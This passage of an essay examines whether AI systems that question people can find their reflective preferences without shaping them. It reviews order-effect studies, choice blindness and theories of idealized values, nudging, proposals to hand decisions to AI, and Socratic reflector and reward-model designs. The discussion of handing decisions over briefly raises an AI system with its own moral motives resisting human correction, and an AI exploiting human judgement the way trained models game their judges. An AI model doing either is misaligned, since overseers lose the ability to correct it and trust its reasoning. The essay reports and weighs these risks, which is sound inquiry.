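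New information between the questions causes more trouble. The data set that failed Wang and Busemeyer's test came from a 1999 poll on whether two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. The share of people giving different answers to the two questions was 15 percentage points higher when Rose came first. Wang and Busemeyer point out that Gallup introduced each question with background on the player's offence, and that their prediction applies only if nothing but the previous answer changes the context. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) questions this defence, because if we count the background as part of each question, there are still two questions in two orders, and the predicted equality should roughly hold.

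Whoever is right, a reflective conversation is more like the baseball poll than the Clinton–Gore poll, because a system helping Ana would tell her things between questions, such as what a carer costs. The system therefore couldn't rely on the equality to predict her answers.

People can also remember their earlier answers. In the standard quantum model, someone asked question A twice in a row is certain to give the same answer, but asking question B in between can remove that certainty if A and B don't commute. In *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014), Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues objected that people should often repeat their answer to A even after B. They showed that the standard theory can't produce both this repetition and an order effect.

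*Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2017) reports an experiment in which 325 online workers were asked about 12 pairs of issues that had previously shown order effects. For each pair, participants rated issue A from 0 to 100, then issue B, then A again. They also had to memorize three-digit numbers, which made it harder to remember their earlier ratings. The standard deviation of each person's changes on issue A averaged about 10 points. It was below 3.5 for a quarter of participants and above 15 for another quarter.

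The experiment had no group that rated A twice in a row, so some of the change may just come from imprecise use of the slider. The instructions also invited people to reconsider by asking what they thought "at this moment", given that they had just thought about B. The missing comparison matters because the quantum model predicts that people will repeat their answer exactly when nothing intervenes. *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that there is very little evidence that they do.

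### The effect of giving a verdict halfway

The polls don't separate the effect of answering the first question from the effect of what that question brings to mind. A study of Polish lawyers comes closer to isolating the effect of having to answer. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) gave 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training summaries of six real criminal cases, each with an incriminating half and an exonerating half. Everyone rated the suspect's guilt at the end of each summary, but for three of the cases they also had to rate it after the first half.

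Participants who gave a rating halfway through the evidence gave more extreme final ratings, in the direction of the evidence they read last. If the second half pointed to innocence, for example, they rated the suspect as less guilty than those who had read the first half without rating it. Participants also gave more weight to whatever evidence came last. There was no clear sign that legal professionals were less susceptible to either effect, although both effects varied by case.

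The participants worked through the booklets at home, so nobody could check that they read the halves in order, and the researchers had not preregistered the study. A laboratory follow-up found both effects again in its first phase. The design is still informative about disturbance because the rated and unrated versions contained the same evidence in the same order. If Ana responds the same way, a system that asks "Where are you leaning now?" halfway through a session may increase the influence of whatever it raises next.

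Under Ana's imaginary rule, the first consideration had the advantage, but these participants favoured the last. Wojciechowski and colleagues also review earlier legal studies in which the first evidence had more influence. Because the direction of the order effect varies, an engineer can't measure it once and subtract it from every result.

### Philosophers and their principles

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether training in careful reasoning reduces the effect of question order on moral judgments. They asked 324 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, and much larger groups of other academics and non-academics, to judge pairs of moral cases in different orders. In one pair, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley, in one case by diverting it toward one person and in the other by pushing one person into its path.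 Participants who began with the pushing case tended to judge the diversion more harshly.

The order effects were about as large among philosophers as in the other groups. At the end, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants about general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm intended as a means from harm merely foreseen. The order of the earlier cases had also affected whether the philosophers endorsed these principles. This matters for reflective preferences because, on many accounts of good reflection, people should revise their judgments about cases in light of their principles. If both depend on the order in which the cases happened to appear, people can't rely on the principles to correct the judgments.

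Schwitzgebel and Cushman followed this up in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case before answering, but this did not reduce the order effects. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue, or expertise on it, were no less susceptible. Both studies relied on volunteers answering hypothetical questions online, and a short pause is a weak test of reflection, so they don't show what would happen after a month of thought about a real decision.

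### False feedback about one's own answers

A questioner usually has to record people's answers and may read them back. Choice-blindness experiments examine what happens when the record is wrong. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked 140 people for their opinions on political issues, then secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite side. When participants reviewed the altered answers, some only had to confirm them, and others also had to give reasons for them.

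Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same issues again, later in the session and a week afterwards, their attitudes had shifted toward the altered answers. The shift was much larger among people who had given reasons for those answers. A second experiment with 232 people replicated these results. People with stronger analytical skills corrected more of the altered answers, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

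So a system that records Ana's preference wrongly can end up changing it, especially if it asks her to explain the wrong version. If she later agreed with the record, that would be weak evidence that it was accurate to begin with. The replication came from the same research team, and a week is a short time for a political attitude to last. Participants also rejected about half of the false answers, which suggests that at least some of their opinions were already definite.

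### From answers to behaviour

Questioning can change people's behaviour as well as their answers. Research on this question-behaviour effect tests whether people act differently after being asked about an action, such as whether they intend to exercise or give blood. Chantelle Wood, Mark Conner and colleagues combined 116 published tests in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (2016) and found that asking changed behaviour by 0.24 standard deviations on average, which is a small effect.

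Angela Rodrigues and colleagues found an even smaller effect in *The Question-Behavior Effect: Genuine Effect or Spurious Phenomenon?* (2015), which analysed only randomized trials on health. They estimated that questioning changed behaviour by an average of 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.13). They also found signs that journals had favoured positive results, so the true average may be lower still.

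Neither result implies that a question changes what people want. Someone who books a blood donation after a survey may have wanted to donate for years and needed a reminder. These studies are good evidence both that asking can have effects after the conversation ends and that a single question usually has little effect.

### Disturbed preferences and missing ones

An order effect has two possible explanations, and an AI system should respond differently to each. Ana may have had a definite preference that the questions disturbed, in which case the system might recover it from what she said and did before the session. If she had no definite preference until someone asked, there is no such preference to recover. Whether this makes neutral questioning impossible depends on a further philosophical argument about path dependence.

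In quantum models, a person may have no definite preference. Busemeyer and Wang call this "superposition", meaning that the person has some potential to give each answer but has not settled on any. They support this with an experiment in which participants saw faces and decided whether to attack or withdraw. When shown faces that were more likely to belong to "bad guys", participants attacked 69% of the time if this was their only decision, but 59% of the time overall if they first had to label the face as good or bad.

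The two figures should have matched if participants privately sorted every face anyway and stating the label made no difference. They didn't match, so at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Busemeyer and Wang reject the private sorting, but the result also fits the view that participants did sort every face and that stating the label changed how they acted on it.

Order effects in surveys are just as ambiguous. Busemeyer and colleagues describe a model by Masanao Ozawa and Andrei Khrennikov in which everyone starts with definite beliefs about two questions, A and B. Some people answer without changing their minds. Others change their belief about B after answering A, to make the two agree or disagree. The model reproduces order effects while allowing people to repeat their earlier answers. It uses the mathematics of quantum measurement, so using that mathematics doesn't require assuming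 that people lack opinions before they are asked.

Evidence gathered separately from the question under study is more useful for telling the two explanations apart. For example, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's comparisons with cash provided another measure of how much people valued a bet. If several methods agree and one does not, it is reasonable to think that a preference existed and that the one method distorted it. If every method gives a different answer, and each gives the same answer again on other days, a definite preference seems much less likely. The corrections in Strandberg's experiments also help somewhat, since a person who spots a false answer must have something to compare it with. But that could be a memory of an opinion formed a few minutes earlier, when the researchers first asked.

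Researchers could test this more directly by questioning the same people in several ways, weeks before an experiment on order effects, and checking whether those whose early answers agreed were less affected by order. Asking people whether their opinions are stable may not be an adequate substitute. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, philosophers' answers to that question didn't identify the ones who resisted the order effect.

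### The people and questions most affected

Some well-designed experiments find no order effect. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 members of a German online panel about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, and the order of the questions made no detectable difference to their answers. Wojciechowski and colleagues mention a similar disagreement in medicine, where one team found that family doctors gave more weight to the last information they read, but a later team found no order effect after changing how it presented the information. Order effects can also be small. In one mock-jury experiment that Wojciechowski and colleagues describe, reversing the order of the prosecution and defence evidence moved the average estimate of guilt from 0.72 to 0.75.

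The largest shifts in Wang and Busemeyer's data come from closely related questions asked one after the other, especially if the second invites a comparison with the first. One of their laboratory experiments asked participants how many white people dislike black people. The share who said many or almost all was 31% when this question came first and 54% when it followed the same question about black people's attitudes to white people. Gallup's national poll had found a shift of only 12 points on the same pair, so the laboratory figure, which came from a much smaller sample, probably exaggerates the effect.

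Unfamiliar subjects also seem to leave people more open to influence. Gallup had to explain who the baseball players were, and support for admitting each one fell by 12 or 13 points when his name came second, though the explanations themselves may have caused part of the fall. Expertise protects people less than one might expect, at least among judges assessing short case summaries and philosophers assessing trolley cases.

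Ana has known her father all her life, so many of her feelings about him may be hard to change. But she has probably never had to weigh his care against a promotion, and a questioner that asks about one right after the other invites the kind of comparison that changed people's answers most in the polls.

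## The argument that no questioning policy is neutral

A careful AI system could avoid many of the mistakes that experiments on questioning have exposed. It could vary the order of topics, describe each option evenly and never ask for a verdict halfway through. According to the following argument, some people's endpoints would still depend on the system's choices.

1. Any reflection that ends must leave out some considerations, and must put the rest in some order and some words.
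2. For some people and some questions, these choices change the endpoint.
3. No way of making these choices is privileged without a value judgement that the person's present attitudes do not settle.
4. So for those people and questions, whoever computes the endpoint has partly decided it.

A policy could be neutral because the person's endpoint is policy-independent, meaning that every admissible policy leads to the same one. Under Premise 2, this is false for some people. A policy could also be neutral, in a looser sense, if it had a special claim to be the right one, as an accurate watch has over a faulty one. Under Premise 3, no policy has such a claim.

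The conclusion doesn't apply to Lonnie, who would presumably want clear fluids however he learned that he was dehydrated. Where it does apply, the system's choice of policy determines only part of the result. If a person would stay close to her brother under every admissible policy but change careers under only half of them, that choice affects only the answer about her career.

Much of the case for the third premise comes from Joe Carlsmith's essay on idealized values, which is about moral philosophy, not AI systems that ask questions. Carlsmith examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealized version of that person would value it. This had been roughly his best guess, but he came to doubt that it could provide the authoritative standard some of its supporters want.

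### Trying every order

The first premise is hard to deny for a conversation with limited time. It looks weaker for a process with unlimited time, which could include every consideration and try every order. But such a process would produce many endpoints and need a rule for combining them.

Suppose three considerations bear on Denny's choice between buying a grand piano and donating the money. His pleasure in playing the grand piano counts 0.8 toward buying it. The lives the money would save count 0.3 toward donating, and the fact that he could enjoy a cheaper piano counts another 0.3. As in Ana's case, a consideration counts half as much if it opposes his current leaning. In the table, positive numbers favour donating, and each row covers two of the six possible orders of the considerations.

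| When his pleasure in playing comes up | Endpoint | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.50 | Piano |
| Second | +0.05 | Donation |
| Last | +0.20 | Donation |

Four of the six orders end in a donation, so a vote favours donating, but the average endpoint is about −0.08, so averaging favours the piano. Reporting only what all six orders agree on would give Denny no answer. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that trying every order can replace the choice of an order with the choice of a combining rule, which can also determine the outcome.

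*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes one such rule. A computer would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths, and some of them would vote and make trades in a parliament. One reader asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within one person when people don't accept it as the final answer to conflicts between persons. Carlsmith notes that a parliament needs voting rules, and he suspects that nobody can identify the best ones without first assuming some values.

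Yudkowsky, commenting on the same proposal, defends the parliament on more modest grounds. He likes it because it sounds like something a programmer could implement, and he doesn't offer it as an ultimate theory of value. That seems a fair reason to use a parliament, but it doesn't make the parliament neutral.

Unlimited time also makes it hard to say where reflection should stop. Carlsmith imagines someone defining his values as whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking each step. He would ask why not a hundred copies, a billion years, or more layers of checking. He limits this complaint to processes whose output is supposed to determine what is valuable. Someone who only wants better advice than her own first thoughts can stop much sooner. An AI system could reasonably aim to give such advice, but its designer would have to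 pick the stopping point.

### Whether reflection converges

These choices would not matter if they all led to the same preferences. Surveys and experiments support the second premise for questioning that lasts minutes, but longer reflection might remove the differences. Carlsmith thinks the order in which people learn, read and experience things might make little difference, provided they avoid obvious missteps.

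His example from ordinary life suggests otherwise. A man meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is keen on cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and begins spending time with libertarians. If he had met someone else, he might have come to value different things. More reflection wouldn't necessarily undo this, because his current values affect what he reads next and whom he trusts.

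Convergence could also be partial. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. If none of them would, he can call that life a mistake even though they disagree about much else. Similarly, a commenter on Gwern's *Against Utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's work, argues that a good account of well-being may leave some pairs of lives unranked, just as a good definition of baldness leaves some heads unclassified. If some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable.

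An AI system could follow this advice by reporting that the person has no determinate reflective preference. That would be more honest than reporting whichever endpoint it happened to reach, but less useful to Ana, who still has to decide where to live. A system acting on her behalf would also still need some way to choose.

A person with no firm views on the matter loses nothing by acting as if the procedures will converge. If they agree, she gains by following them, and if they don't, there was no right answer to miss. But a committed altruist could lose something she thinks is worth defending if she defers to a procedure whose result is arbitrary.

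Convergence wouldn't guarantee a good result either. Carlsmith raises the possibility of an idea so captivating that every version of him would succumb to it on the way to full information, whatever precautions they took. Every questioning policy would then lead to the same endpoint, but his present self might still regard it as a disaster.

Nobody has observed the same person reflect for years along several routes, so the second premise is much better supported for short sessions than for long ones. The evidence from short sessions is enough for an argument about assistants that people might use for an hour or a week, but it doesn't show that a much longer process would remain path-dependent.

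### Privileging full information

Even if the endpoints differ, one policy might deserve priority because it gives the person all the facts. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, illustrates the appeal of this idea with a man who wants to see someone hanged, but loses that desire when he learns that the person is the defence attorney, not the accused. The change is clearly an improvement, and the information seems to be responsible for it.

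Carlsmith finds full information the most compelling candidate for a privileged procedure. A fully informed person has nothing left to learn about the world. But he thinks its appeal depends partly on cases like Loeb's, where someone is mistaken about what an action would achieve. Betty's wish to impress her friend and Francene's circular preferences are not mistakes of this kind. Carlsmith argues that if the facts we already have can't settle what to want for its own sake, the remaining facts won't either. This assumes that none of the remaining facts are moral facts, which a moral realist would deny.

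Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes a person whose fully informed self goes through a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require. The informed self now wants the actual self to convert too. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for the actual self to do so, even after hearing what the informed self wants. Another informed self with the same facts could have stayed secular, so an AI system that consulted only the convert would have made a choice that the information left open.

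The idea of a fully informed self also has problems. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices between lives that would turn us into different people, such as a religious or secular life, or a life in business or the arts. Whichever we choose, we will come to value some of what it contains. An advisor would need to appreciate both lives fully before comparing them. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, gives the example of a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness. These lives require opposite sensibilities, and an advisor who could take on either at will might have no stable character on which to base a preference.

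Rosati also argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that an advisor's wishes for her may not. For example, the advisor must empathise with the person's friends to understand how much she hurts them by listing their faults. If the person herself lacks that empathy, she may not care about what the advisor wishes for her.

David Sobel made the role of order explicit in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). He asked how an informed agent could learn what various lives are like. Without living them, she may miss what she can learn only by experience, but if she lives them one after another, the earlier ones may change how she experiences the later ones. A quiet village life might seem dull after a life of fame but satisfying before it. She could instead have amnesia between lives. But she may then judge the same life differently from different standpoints,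 and she will need a way to decide which judgement counts.

Yudkowsky thinks that an AI system could avoid the amnesia problem, because it can evaluate a person's possible lives without forgetting any of them. He finds the order problem much harder. His partial answer is that the best judge of a life may not be someone who has lived it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want a system to count that as a reason to give it to him now. He would prefer a system to model how his current values judge his possible futures. This makes the result less dependent on the order of experiences, but it treats his current values as authoritative, when reflection was supposed to examine whether they should be.

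Gwern instead rejects Sobel's assumption that the informed agent must never err. No way of making moral decisions could meet that standard in every imaginable situation, so failing to meet it is not a defect specific to full-information theories. This is a good reply if the order of experiences makes only a small difference. But if the order determines whether the agent prefers the village or fame, the agent's fallibility is no reason to trust the order that someone happened to choose.

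Norlin points out that Rosati never proves an ideal advisor impossible, and that her criticisms apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about her options. A theory could instead require the person to know everything she is capable of knowing. This makes the advisor more plausible, but it brings back the problem of selection, because nobody has time to learn everything she could know.

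Carlsmith also considers what a being with all the facts would be like, by imagining "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light in complicated patterns, and he can't explain its appeal in terms the ordinary Joe would understand. Galaxy Joe warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't know whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or become an alien, and he can't settle it by noting that he would agree with galaxy Joe after the same transformation.

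### Letting the person choose the procedure

An AI system could avoid imposing a procedure by asking the person how she wants to reflect. If she trusted calm deliberation more than strong emotion, the system would wait until she was calm. On this proposal, her own attitudes supply the value judgement that is missing according to the third premise.

Carlsmith objects that people may be as conflicted about procedures as about anything else, and that asking someone to resolve this conflict by her favourite procedure is like asking a group to vote on how to vote. He also finds it unclear why attitudes about procedures should outrank other attitudes. One of his characters, Harriet, wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't. Most of us hope the wish wins, but both are desires, and he asks why one should take priority because it is about the other.

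He also objects that this approach would make the person's choice of procedure infallible. If a method of reflection she endorses implies that she should give up something she cherishes, she might reasonably doubt the method. Other people may prefer procedures that never test their false beliefs.

This last objection is stronger against a theory of value than against an assistant. A person can authorise a procedure without thinking it infallible, and she can stop if she dislikes where it is going. When someone has a clear and settled view of how she wants to reflect, her present attitudes favour some questioning policies over others, so the third premise is weaker in her case.

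The argument that no questioning policy is neutral probably holds at least partly. Someone may want privacy, honest information and a week to think, but have no view about whether her father or her job should come up first. Even if she does, she is unlikely to have a view about every possible order of ten considerations, or about every follow-up question and its wording. A policy that respects all her instructions can still involve choices they don't cover.

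Rosati doubts that a full-information account can properly address the question of what kind of person to become, because it identifies a person with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. An AI system could therefore consider Harriet's ideals along with her spite, but it would still need to decide how much weight to give each.

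### Letting the result endorse the procedure

Another possibility is to choose the procedure that a person would endorse after going through it. Carlsmith tests this by imagining a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. After reading it, he would think it had shown him a more compelling way to live, but before reading it, he sees it as something like brainwashing.

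If the altruist's idealization includes reading the novel, he becomes an egoist who is glad he read it; otherwise, he remains an altruist who is glad he didn't. Either way, he endorses the procedure that produced his values, so an AI system can't use his endorsement to decide whether to recommend the book. Carlsmith makes the same point with an experience machine, a device that produces bliss. People who try it come to regard time in the machine as the highest good, and those who haven't tried it may call that an addiction.

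He concludes that "self-ratification is too cheap". Someone who could brainwash a person into wanting only paperclips could probably also get him to describe the brainwashing as seeing the light. Many procedures would therefore pass a test of self-ratification, including some that almost everyone would reject in advance.

The test can still be useful when a procedure fails it. If a person looks back on a week with an AI system and feels that it hurried her into a decision, that is evidence against the system's policy. Her approval would be weaker evidence for the policy, because the process that changed her mind may also have produced the approval.

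Carlsmith ends by giving up the search for a procedure that settles the matter on its own. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, even if every procedure led to it. On his view, our idealized selves are possible advisors, and we partly create our values by choosing which of them to follow.

If he is right, an AI system can tell someone what she would want after a certain process, but she would still have to decide how much weight to give the answer. By then, hearing the answer may have changed what she wants.

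### Better and worse influence

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made a similar claim about unavoidable influence in *Nudge* (2008). They call the arrangement in which people make decisions "choice architecture". A school cafeteria has to put the food somewhere, and children take more of what is easy to see and reach. Thaler and Sunstein argue that since the manager can't avoid influencing the children, she may as well arrange the food to make them better off.

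Critics have replied that even if some influence is inevitable, not every deliberate use of it is justified. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), object to policies that exploit flaws in people's decision-making, even for their benefit. They argue that the resulting choices reflect the policy designer's tactics as well as people's own evaluation of the options. In the terms used here, a cafeteria with fruit at eye level involves selection if the fruit just happens to be there, and steering if the manager put it there because of what the children would then choose.

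This reply applies to AI questioners too. A system must start somewhere, but that doesn't justify choosing the starting point that will produce the endpoint its developer prefers. Even if no policy is neutral, it doesn't follow that all policies are equally acceptable. A policy of telling someone the truth about a carer's price is better than one of concealing it, even if both influence her decision.

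The cafeteria comparison is less helpful for deciding what counts as a benefit. Thaler and Sunstein want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". If a student already wants to eat more fruit, we can judge the cafeteria by whether it helps her do so. But if her preference depends on how the food is arranged, she may favour whichever arrangement she got. An AI system has the same problem when the standard is the reflective preference it is still computing.

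Some comparisons don't need that standard. Carlsmith discusses a criterion from a conversation with Carl Shulman, under which persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. If an orator or a pattern of pixels could convince someone of anything, it means little that she was convinced of this particular thing. Carlsmith thinks the criterion is incomplete. People become attached to the town they grew up in, and would have become attached to a different one if they had grown up there, but few of us regard that attachment as illegitimate. A harmful idea may also persuade people because of its content. The criterion can therefore give us reason to suspect a policy, but it wouldn't count against the egoist novel if the novel works only because of its particular message.

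### Trusting AI systems with moral reflection

A more optimistic view is that influence is harmless if it works through good reasons. If an AI system changes someone's mind with a sound argument, she has learned something, and it hardly matters that the system chose when to present it. On this view, AI systems that reason well might be trusted to reflect on people's behalf.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends a strong version of this trust. The essay recommends eventually letting AI systems make most high-stakes decisions if they are aligned, very good at philosophy and open to changing their values. Their desires should be fairly stable and change "only in response to good reasons". The systems should also prove themselves on smaller decisions first, such as running a company.

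Bentham's Bulldog argues that human control carries serious moral risks. Past societies practised systematic discrimination and torture, and it would be surprising if ours were the first to make no comparable mistakes. Values will also drift over long periods unless someone locks them in. Forgoing AI reflection therefore wouldn't leave human values untouched, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks asking no questions is neutral.

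The case is strongest if there are moral facts. A good order of considerations would then be one that helps people find those facts, as a good order of lessons helps a student learn algebra. The third premise would therefore fail for moral questions. But this wouldn't help much with choosing between two acceptable careers, because morality may permit either.

Bentham's Bulldog says that if there are no moral facts, AI systems should seek a compromise among the theories that humans would hold after ideal reflection. In the essay's example, half of humanity would come to believe that total welfare is what matters, the rest would divide between two other views, and each view would get a matching share of votes in an imaginary parliament. Those shares are based on the reflective preferences of all humanity. If those preferences depend on how people reflect, an AI system that works them out will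 help decide how many votes each view gets.

Bentham's Bulldog partly anticipates this. The essay concedes that it could be "disastrous" to hand decisions to an AI system after it has carried out arbitrary reflection, and therefore requires strong evidence that the system is good at philosophy. It suggests building benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether AI systems surpass the best humans. It also cites with approval a passage from Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, which directs Claude toward a universal ethics if one exists, and otherwise toward a "basin of consensus" that humanity's moral traditions would reach as they develop in ways people endorse. If neither exists, the passage directs Claude toward the document's own ideals, as refined by processes that people committed to those ideals would readily endorse. This last step uses people's existing attitudes to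 decide how reflection should proceed, so it faces the difficulties Carlsmith found with that approach.

*AI strategy given the need for good reflection* also argues that if moral reflection leads to roughly the same place from any good enough starting point, then any agent that starts from such a point and reflects well could be trusted with the future. The essay calls relying directly on this "pretty shaky". It favors trying to align AI systems with humans first and giving them some moral education as a backup. Even the backup is risky, because a system with its own moral motives might resist human correction.

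Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, worries that AI systems could corrupt human values even if they are trying to help and nobody intends harm. He argues that we can only measure progress in philosophy by human judgement, and that it may be easier for a system to exploit that judgement than to make real progress. He compares this to training language models with other models as judges, where researchers keep finding that the trained model learns to produce whatever the judge rates highly. He would prefer a long pause in AI development while people work on these problems.

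His worry casts doubt on the requirement that values change only for good reasons. People have to recognise a good reason before they can check that an AI system responded to one, and a persuasive system may influence which reasons they recognise as good. Professional philosophers can't entirely remove this problem, since the order in which they saw cases affected their judgements and even the principles they endorsed. Sound reasons can also fail to settle which values a person ends up with, as happened with Ana.

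This means that a system's skill in argument is poor evidence that it deserves trust, unless someone can check its arguments in a way that doesn't depend on being persuaded by them. It doesn't show that AI systems will reflect worse than people do. Political leaders may be hurried, self-interested and no better at philosophy, and Dai thinks good strategic advice from AI systems could help a great deal if there is no pause.

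One possible check is to compare several systems. To guard against companies that build AI to serve their own interests, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could hand over power only when the leading models from different developers agree on a plan. Dai points out that AI systems might give different people very different answers, which this kind of comparison could reveal. It would be less likely to reveal a bias the systems share, for instance because their developers trained them to satisfy similar judges.

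## Socratic questioners

A persuasive AI system may convince people with bad reasons as easily as with good ones. A Socratic questioner is meant to avoid this by having the person supply the reasons. If Ana decided to move home after such a conversation, she could trace the decision to things she had said herself.

The name comes from Plato's dialogues, in which Socrates compares himself to a midwife who helps other people give birth to ideas. In the *Meno*, he asks an enslaved boy how to draw a square with twice the area of another, and the boy reaches the right answer by replying to questions. But Socrates draws the diagonal that the answer depends on, because he already knows the proof. This does no harm, since the boy can check the answer by counting triangles. Ana has no comparable way to check her answer, so it matters more who chose the questions.

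### The claim to neutrality

The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an AI assistant to help people become better at moral reasoning themselves in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020). It would question the user about her view, help her get the facts right, ask what she meant by her terms and point out gaps in her logic, but leave the decision to her. Others had suggested systems that would make moral decisions for people, or would work out what a person should do from her stated values.

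A Socratic assistant still chooses what to ask about. If it asks Ana what she means by "duty" but not what she means by "a good career", she will examine only one of those values.

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) describe a version for politics, which they call an AI reflector. It would question many people privately about a political issue, prompt each to reflect on their answers, and summarize where they agree and disagree. In a table comparing ways of finding out what the public wants, Revel and Pénigaud rate framing as "Heavy" in opinion polls and "None" in AI reflectors.

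That rating seems too generous. People answer a reflector in their own words, so a fixed list of options doesn't frame their answers. But Revel and Pénigaud also want the reflector to offer testimonies, arguments and contradictory facts "as needed", and a language model would have to judge when someone needs a fact and which one. They recognise this danger later in the paper, where they ask how a reflector could prompt thought without coercing people into a particular view. They also deny that a collective will exists independently of the procedure for finding it. They would therefore use the reflector's summary to guide public debate, but not to make binding decisions.

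### How a questioner picks its next question

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a reflector based on this proposal and published its full instructions in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. Suppose Ana uses it. She first rates her agreement with moving home from 1 to 7, and the system receives her rating. It then invites her to share her thoughts, and she says her father shouldn't be alone.

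The language model's instructions include a list of questions to work through silently before each reply, such as what the user has already made clear, what "remains important but under explored", and whether another question would help more than a summary. Ana has given a clear reason, so the instructions discourage asking for more reasons on the same side. The model can ask how the move would work in practice, ask how someone who disagreed might see it, or introduce one competing consideration itself. Its reply should be two or three sentences long and deal with one aspect at a time.

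The model selects topics by deciding what is important. Ana hasn't mentioned her sister, her promotion or the price of a carer, and the instructions don't rank them, so the ranking comes from the model's training and whatever it has inferred about her. Seven minutes may leave time for only a handful of replies, so some of these topics may never come up. In the last two minutes the model sums up her view to give her a clear takeaway, and it also chooses the wording.

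The instructions also forbid the model to argue for either side, to praise or criticise her position, or to try to make her less extreme. A model could obey all these rules and still begin with either the sister or the promotion, so the rules exclude some policies but don't determine which of the rest to use. Even the sensible rule against collecting more reasons for one side can affect the result, because someone whose first reason was weak and whose second was strong might never get to the second.

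### Turning a dialogue into a reward model

Some systems use a reflective conversation to train or guide other AI systems. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes one that produces a personal reward model, a program that evaluates behaviour as a particular person would. Developers more often fit a single reward model to many people's judgments, which can override minority views. In the first of two studies, participants decided whether a simulated agent picking apples among its neighbours' orchards was behaving "respectfully".

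The system first sorts recorded examples of behaviour into clusters and shows the person the most typical example from each. She says whether the agent was respectful in each example, and why. A language model then guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others she could consider. She responds to these suggestions, and if they have changed her view, she goes back over the examples.

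Once she says that her view is stable, the system turns to a second set of examples and looks for the one it is least sure about. For each example τ, the language model estimates the probability p₁ that she would call it respectful and the probability p₀ that she would call it disrespectful. The uncertainty is

U(τ) = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

The system asks about the example with the highest uncertainty, adds the person's answer to the record and recalculates. It stops when the highest remaining uncertainty falls below a threshold its designers set.

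Suppose a similar system asks Ana about imagined situations. It estimates a 90% chance that she would move if her father could no longer live alone, 55% if he fell but recovered, and 30% if her sister moved in with him. If the only other answer is that she would stay, the uncertainties are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6, so the system asks about the fall.

This fills gaps in the model efficiently, but it finds only gaps that show up as uncertainty. If the system had recorded that Ana was willing to move but omitted her condition that her sister can't help, it might give a 95% chance of her moving even with her sister next door. The uncertainty would then be 0.1, and the system might never ask about the one case that would expose its mistake. An early misrepresentation can therefore affect which questions the system asks later.

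The suggested features are a more direct influence. Blair and colleagues interviewed participants afterwards and concluded that the suggestions "actively shaped" what they meant by respect. Some people refined their definitions and others took up new considerations, although at least one kept their original view. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit because they think people construct their preferences in unfamiliar situations anyway. It may well be one, but it also means the system helped shape the definition it was learning.

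Among 21 participants, the reward models had an average accuracy of 68%, compared with 59% for a similar system without the reflective dialogue and 50% for guessing. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas involving a self-driving car, and the reward models' accuracy was 65%, compared with 53% for the system without the dialogue. These results are harder to interpret because participants gave their test answers after the dialogue. If the system suggested that someone consider who owned each orchard, and she adopted the idea, the reward model would predict her later answers better because the idea was already in its transcript. Its accuracy could rise even if it had learned nothing about what she thought before the dialogue.

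Blair and colleagues could have separated these effects by also collecting answers before the dialogue, though asking for them would also have influenced people. In the car study, the reward models still disagreed with the person about roughly one dilemma in three. They ran on GPT-3.5, and a newer language model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but its suggestions would not necessarily influence people less.

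### Seven minutes with a reflector

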